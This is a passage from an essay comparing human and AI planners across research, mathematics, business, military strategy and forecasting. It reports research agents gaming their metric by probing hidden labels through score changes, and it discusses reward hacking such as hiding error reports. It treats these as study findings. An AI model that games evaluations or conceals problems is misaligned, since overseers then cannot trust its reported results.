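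More detailed plans produced worse results. A fixed workflow made agents propose ideas, write a plan, write code and so on in order, which led them to run full experiments too early. Without the workflow, they first tested the assumption behind an idea with a small experiment. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were too similar, and others sounded sensible but failed after the agents had committed to them. These comparisons come from development runs and are less certain than the main results.

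The directions probably helped because they differed from each other, not because people had unusual insight into the problem. Another AI, or even a random draw from a list of methods, might have worked as well. Either way, people can set directions at this level in minutes without limiting the agents' freedom to adapt.

The researchers contributed more by choosing the measure of success and deciding which results to trust. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On coding problems, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and Anthropic says it found and disqualified the entries.

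The best method also worked on new datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. But when the team tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Again, public benchmarks could already measure the goals.

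### What a spread in research taste would be worth

Forecasters who want to know how fast AI could improve itself need a number for how much planners differ. The *AI Futures Model*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project (2025), treats research taste as the amount of value a project gets from each experiment. In the model,

$$\text{research effort} = \text{taste} \times \text{experiment throughput}$$

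where throughput depends on coding labour and computing power. Doubling the planners' taste is therefore worth as much as doubling the throughput.

The model gives the median researcher at a leading AI company a taste of 1 and assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution. The best researcher, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, originally had a taste of 3.7. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Eli Lifland raised this to 4 and Brendan Halstead chose 4.35. With a value of 4, someone $z$ standard deviations above the median has a taste of

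$$T(z) = 4^{\,z/3.1}$$

so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.56.

With the same workers and computing power, the share of research effort lost by keeping a human planner is $1 - T_{\text{human}}/T_{\text{AI}}$. Compared with an AI that matches the best researcher, a median planner loses 75%, a planner two standard deviations above the median loses 39%, and the best researcher loses nothing. A company that lets only its best researchers direct the AI could therefore keep human planners for much longer while losing little research effort.

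In the model, AI replaces each researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average taste of those who remain. This may understate the importance of the people at the top, since a research director's choices affect everyone's experiments.

The numbers are also weakly supported. AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland's change came partly from an early look at the TasteVal results, so the two aren't independent evidence. The model also uses a single number for problem choice, experiment design and interpretation, although the tests above suggest that an AI can be good at one and poor at another.

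### Famous problems in mathematics

The mathematics results of autumn 2026 show how little effort it can take a human to set a goal for AI. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog.

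Choosing these problems took almost no effort or taste, because generations of mathematicians had already agreed that they were important. An AI could hardly have chosen much better, so the planner gap was close to zero at that level. The answers are also unusually easy to check. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with versions in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so a wrong proof would not have misled anyone for long.

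Insisting that people also set the subgoals could have severely hindered the work. A long proof needs intermediate results, called lemmas, and finding the right ones is a large part of the difficulty. Human mathematicians had been choosing lemmas for the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without reaching a proof. They also had to prove those lemmas without today's AI, so this history doesn't isolate the effect of their planning. Still, it suggests that requiring a person to approve every step in advance might have prevented the proof.

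Most research has no such list of agreed goals. Even in mathematics, somebody has to decide which new questions deserve attention, and this choice will matter more as AI works through the famous problems.

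## Business, political and military strategy

Strategy means choosing the few high-level goals that determine how an organisation uses most of its resources, such as which market a company enters or which war a country fights. Results seem to depend heavily on these choices. Each one commits a lot of money or many lives, feedback can take years, and the choice often can't be reversed. In the formula for the loss from a wrong goal, the daily loss, the delay and the irreversible damage are therefore all large.

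The military historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray defended a strong version of this view in *Lessons of War* (1988), after a long study of how seven great powers fought between 1914 and 1945. They argued that armies can correct mistakes in tactics and in operations, the campaigns that serve a strategy, but that political and strategic mistakes last. Fighting a war is therefore mostly execution of the planning that went into choosing it.

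In December 1941, Hitler declared war on the United States while the Soviet army was counterattacking near Moscow and Britain was still undefeated. German forces kept winning battles well into 1942, but the three countries could build far more tanks and aircraft than Germany. A more skilful army could have delayed Germany's defeat but probably not prevented it.

The fall of France in 1940 is a counterexample, because it followed from an operational mistake that France never got the chance to correct. Britain and France had a reasonable strategy of fighting a long war, in which a blockade and their combined economies would wear Germany down. But their commanders sent their best mobile forces into Belgium and left the Ardennes forest weakly defended. The Germans broke through there, and France signed an armistice within six weeks. Whether a mistake lasts seems to depend on how quickly it does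 damage and how much, as well as on whether the decision was strategic or operational.

Companies can also gain a lot without changing their strategy, as the Indian textile plants did. Even where strategy matters most, having a human choose it loses little unless an AI would choose a much better one.

### The case against the AI chief executive

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that an AI strategist would have only a small advantage. It distinguishes goals by how soon people can judge the result. Designing a bridge or writing software is a short-term goal, because others can test the result as soon as it is finished. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

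Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields and that someone may build an AI that pursues long-term goals. They ask whether such a system would beat people helped by AI with short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

Their first premise is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the time horizon gets longer. Many real systems are chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into large ones. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but beyond some horizon both do equally badly.

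A standard calculation for chaotic systems shows why the returns diminish. If an initial error $\varepsilon$ doubles every $d$ days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $E$, the forecast stays useful for

$$T = d \times \log_2(E/\varepsilon)$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, measuring the starting point ten times as precisely adds about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days, although it is probably much harder to achieve.

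The second premise is that organisations don't choose their leaders from among the very top scorers on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman cite data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
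| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They also cite Steve Jobs's success at Apple and failure at NeXT as a sign that leadership talent doesn't transfer easily between companies.

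The third premise is that processing information quickly is AI's main advantage over people. Together, the premises imply that AI will help most with work whose results people can check soon, so an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. People could then remain competitive while still setting the strategy themselves, using short-term AI for everything else.

This leaves room for AI advisers that simulate the effects of a decision and explain them in terms of a measure people understand. For example, an adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Barak and Edelman doubt the value of strategies that no one can explain this way, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through an enormous number of possible replies. They think company boards would be unlikely to give such a strategy the blind trust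 it would require.

### Do the premises hold?

#### Growth without a ceiling

Critics of the essay objected that chaos destroys foresight only in systems that stay within fixed bounds, as the atmosphere does. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries. Suppose one strategy makes a company grow by 5% a year and another by 8%. After 30 years, the company is 4.3 times its original size under the first and 10.1 times under the second. The second strategy is clearly better, even though nobody could predict sales in year 23 under either.

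Barak replied that a trend like this is the predictable part of the future, that a simple rule captures it about as well as a complicated model, and that the rest is noise. The critics answered that fast and slow processes run at the same time, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work down to next week's decisions. The disagreement is over whether a very capable AI would notice choices that change a growth rate and that a competent executive would miss. The unpredictability of individual years doesn't settle this.

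#### What the Swedish scores can't measure

The Swedish data are weak evidence about the value of intelligence. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group of geniuses could average at most two standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of larger companies also tend to score higher, as one would expect if ability helped.

Critics also pointed out that companies select leaders on several traits at once, including charisma, experience and luck. Very few people are exceptional in all of them, so most leaders will be only moderately exceptional in each. If companies pick the best 1 in 1,000 candidates by overall suitability, those leaders will average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. If suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with test scores, their test scores will average only 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations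 above the mean, which matches the Swedish figure for large companies. But each extra standard deviation of ability would still raise a leader's suitability by a quarter of a standard deviation if the other traits stayed the same.

It is unknown whether this continues far beyond the human range. Barak answered the critics that nobody has found evidence of a level at which extra intelligence suddenly starts to matter much more for leaders. That is fair, but no human data could provide such evidence, and extra intelligence could keep benefiting leaders steadily without any sudden change.

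#### Can people judge the work without waiting for results?

Another objection concerns how a company trains the AI engineers that are supposed to keep the human-led firm competitive. It can have people read and judge the code and the reasons for it, or it can run the code and reward whatever makes users happy in the first hour. Relying only on human review may handicap the engineers, because running the code reveals problems that reviewers miss, especially when the engineers are more skilled than the reviewers.

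Rewarding an AI for results encourages reward hacking, such as hiding error reports. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains against it, the AI may learn to hide problems for longer, which brings back the long-range incentives that MONA removes.

Barak replied that managers would give each AI a simple target, such as a faster website, and that separate systems would write, test and evaluate the code. The critics agreed that this might work, but compared it to a layperson settling an argument between senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. Barak and Edelman's recommended division of labour therefore depends on people being able to check short-term work, and checking may become harder as the AI workers improve.

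#### Small advantages in repeated decisions

A modest advantage in strategy can matter if rivals compete many times. Suppose two firms, one of them led by AI, bid for the same contracts. The quality of their bids varies by the same amount, but the AI-led firm's average bid is better by 0.3 standard deviations. It wins 58% of the contracts, which might go unnoticed for some time. Over 25 contracts, it has about an 80% chance of winning the majority. In a single bid, or a single war, luck could easily hide the same advantage.

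The line between the two kinds of work is also less clear than the essay suggests. One reader commented that engineers and scientists often need long-term plans, while many companies mostly care about the next quarter. The reader cited the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

### Hurricanes and the limits of prediction

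Weather forecasting is a good test of the first premise because the atmosphere is chaotic and forecasters can check their predictions within days. Barak and Edelman used weather as an example of how complex models lose their advantage over simple ones at longer horizons.

AI has since made useful hurricane forecasts possible further ahead. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a paper in *Nature* in August found that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. The model also indicated a full week in advance that Hurricane Isaias could form. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models predicted that Isaias would move towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle.

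Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, which human specialists refine. The results cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6. The model's advantage was largest and clearest in forecasts four and five days ahead, reaching 30% at five days.

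Barak and Edelman's curve therefore has the right general shape, but forecasters in 2022 had not reached the point where more skill stops helping. A company or a government may be in the same position. But the gains so far cover days, and don't show that anyone will ever forecast a particular hurricane months ahead. Strategy usually concerns much longer periods, and competitors, unlike storms, can react to a forecast.

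#### What the human forecasters add

Human specialists at the Hurricane Center still make forecasts steadier, a benefit that average error doesn't measure. Computer models can shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every 6 or 12 hours. If officials followed every shift, they might order an evacuation, cancel it and then order it again. The Center's forecasters therefore adjust the predicted path gradually, even though this makes their errors slightly larger.

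For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped around before they stabilised. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who analysed the data, thought the official forecast settled on the right track faster and more consistently. A business strategist has a similar reason not to follow every new forecast, because a company that changes direction each month wastes most of its work.

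The center's operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that specialists are now more important than ever, because they decide which models best fit a particular storm and take account of live data from aircraft and satellites. Brown has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the AI models have not always been the ones to trust. Before New York's largest snowstorm in a decade, in February 2026, a traditional American model consistently predicted heavy snow while AI forecasts were less certain. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that many human forecasters also hesitated, partly because of the older model's past record. Having people choose between models helps only if they can tell which one is right for a given storm.

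An AI can also be very good at one part of a problem and very bad at another. The European weather centre's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting hurricanes' paths in 2025. But it underestimated their strength so badly that a simple historical average did better, according to Local 10. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut these errors to a third of their previous size in tests on the 2025 season.

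### Forecasting elections, wars and markets

Political and economic forecasts are closer to what strategists need. AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as whether a party will win an election.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A system from Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern novel events, so the AI can't simply extend a trend in the data.

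The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment, the company that represents the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline did not change.

Live contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem, because professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of AI systems against a team of professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

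| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in the last season was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so an organisation with an outstanding human forecaster might gain nothing by switching.

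These headline scores don't show how the comparison changes as forecasts look further ahead. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking after only 50 days, so early rankings depend on questions that resolve quickly. A 2022 tournament gives a little evidence about longer periods, but it compared only people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists in fields such as nuclear war and pandemics were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. This could mean that forecasting skill matters less over three years, but the specialists' knowledge may have made up for their lack of practice.

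#### From predicting events to choosing between plans

A good forecaster isn't necessarily a good strategist. A company that is deciding whether to enter the Brazilian market needs to know the expected value of each option:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{enter}] - \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{stay out}]$$

Conditional forecasts, which say what would happen if somebody made a particular choice, are much harder to check than ordinary forecasts. If a company enters Brazil, nobody learns what would have happened if it had stayed out. A forecaster could be right about Brazil's growth, interest rates and elections and still be wrong about which option is better.

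Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges. It is unclear how much of AI's success on ordinary questions carries over to other kinds. A strategist also has to think of the options before forecasting their outcomes, and forecasting questions never test that ability.

It is also uncertain how much AI advice helps a human forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. This result supports Barak and Edelman's view that people with AI tools are much stronger competitors than people without them, but it doesn't show that they do better than the AI alone.

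### Picking winners among new ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) make the most direct comparison of human and AI judgement in business. They asked human and AI forecasters which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All the projects started after the models' training data ended, and the forecasters had to answer before the fundraising closed, so none of them could look up the results.

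The AI models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons each, and the researchers turned these into a ranking. A group of 346 managers compared pairs using the same information. Three investors with business degrees ranked all the projects under supervision and without any technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Managers and investors | 0.04–0.45 |
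| Several leading AI models | above 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |

Gemini ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster. In the selection model, the project that looks best out of 30 beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.74 and by 0.9 at a correlation of 0.45. That gap could be worth a lot of money because the amounts raised varied by orders of magnitude. If each standard deviation multiplied the amount by five, for example, the AI's pick would typically raise about 2.6 times as much as the person's.

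Averaging the forecasts of many people or models didn't beat the best single model, and neither did teams of people and AI. The result for teams is discouraging for Barak and Edelman's human-led firm. An executive who overrules a better forecaster half the time would lose about half its benefit.

Csaszar and colleagues suggest that AI's consistency may partly explain its success, since people often give different answers to the same question on different days. They also cite research finding that experience carrying out projects made entrepreneurs worse at predicting how soon a product would reach the market. If this is common, promoting the best executor to planner could widen the planner gap.

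These results show a large planner gap for one narrow kind of choice. The forecasters had a finished description of each project and predicted how much money the public would give it over a short campaign. They didn't have to invent a project, respond to a competitor or run a company for ten years. The managers came from an online survey platform and had little at stake, and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Choosing Gemini as the best model after seeing the results also somewhat overstates its skill, although several other models did well too.

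### Teaching entrepreneurs to test their theories

The planner gap also depends on how well people plan, which training can improve. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues tested this with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. A randomly chosen half also learned to work like scientists, by writing down why they expected their idea to succeed and then testing each assumption.

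A founder who planned to sell meal kits to students, for instance, might first check whether students cook at all, and decide in advance which answer would count against the idea. Over about a year, the founders with the extra training earned more revenue and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

A larger 2024 study by the same group combined four trials covering 759 firms. The training made founders more likely to abandon an idea. It also seemed to make them change direction a few times, rather than never or many times. Better planning should have these effects when feedback is available.

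The trials are about as close as business research gets to improving only the planning, and they support the view that the quality of the plan affects how new ventures perform. But the founders also carried out their own plans, so some of the benefit may have come from better execution. The trials had no group that received equally good training in execution, so they can't show whether start-ups are planning-bound.

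AI could teach or support the same habits, but the tool's design seems to matter. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Camuffo and colleagues in which the type of AI assistant affected whether people examined their ideas critically or left the thinking to the assistant. They also cite research in which using a language model changed how broadly people thought about a strategic decision but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

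### AI in simulated companies

Simulations, unlike forecasting contests, let an AI make a long series of connected decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a daily fee, and was scored on the value of its cash and goods at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person.

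The human baseline was one person's single attempt, so the comparison is very rough, and the models are now long out of date. Their failures are more informative. Even the best models had runs that collapsed after a small mistake, such as acting as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. Each decision was simple, but keeping track of orders and money for months was hard. The test therefore measures reliable execution at least as much as strategy.

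Csaszar and colleagues, discussing Allen and McDonald's 2026 test of AI in a business simulation, point out that in any simulation the designer has already fixed how much each choice pays, while real markets change in ways that nobody has written down. An AI might do well by learning the designer's assumptions, without any foresight about real companies. It could also do badly in a simulation that rewards outdated business theories.

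The evidence that results depend heavily on strategy is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a large gap between human and AI planners. AI clearly beats ordinary managers at some short-range business predictions and roughly matches the best people at forecasting events. Nobody seems to have compared human and AI strategists over several years with similar organisations carrying out their plans. A board that expects an AI to choose strategy much better or much worse than its chief executive is mostly extrapolating.

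### Who decides what counts as success?

In politics, and to a lesser extent in business and war, people also disagree about what a good result would be. An AI might correctly forecast that a new motorway would raise a region's income by 2% and destroy a forest that many residents love. The government cannot learn from a forecast how much income the forest is worth to the residents. If they want to keep the forest, an AI that maximises income would be the worse planner, even if all its predictions were right.

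The planner gap can therefore be negative for choosing goals and positive for choosing how to reach them. A government could choose the goals itself and let AI systems compare routes, costs and likely effects. But this division is hard to maintain when people adopt a goal partly because they think it is achievable. A finance minister who learns from an AI that a promised tax cut would probably cause a recession may want to change the promise and not just the way to fulfil it.
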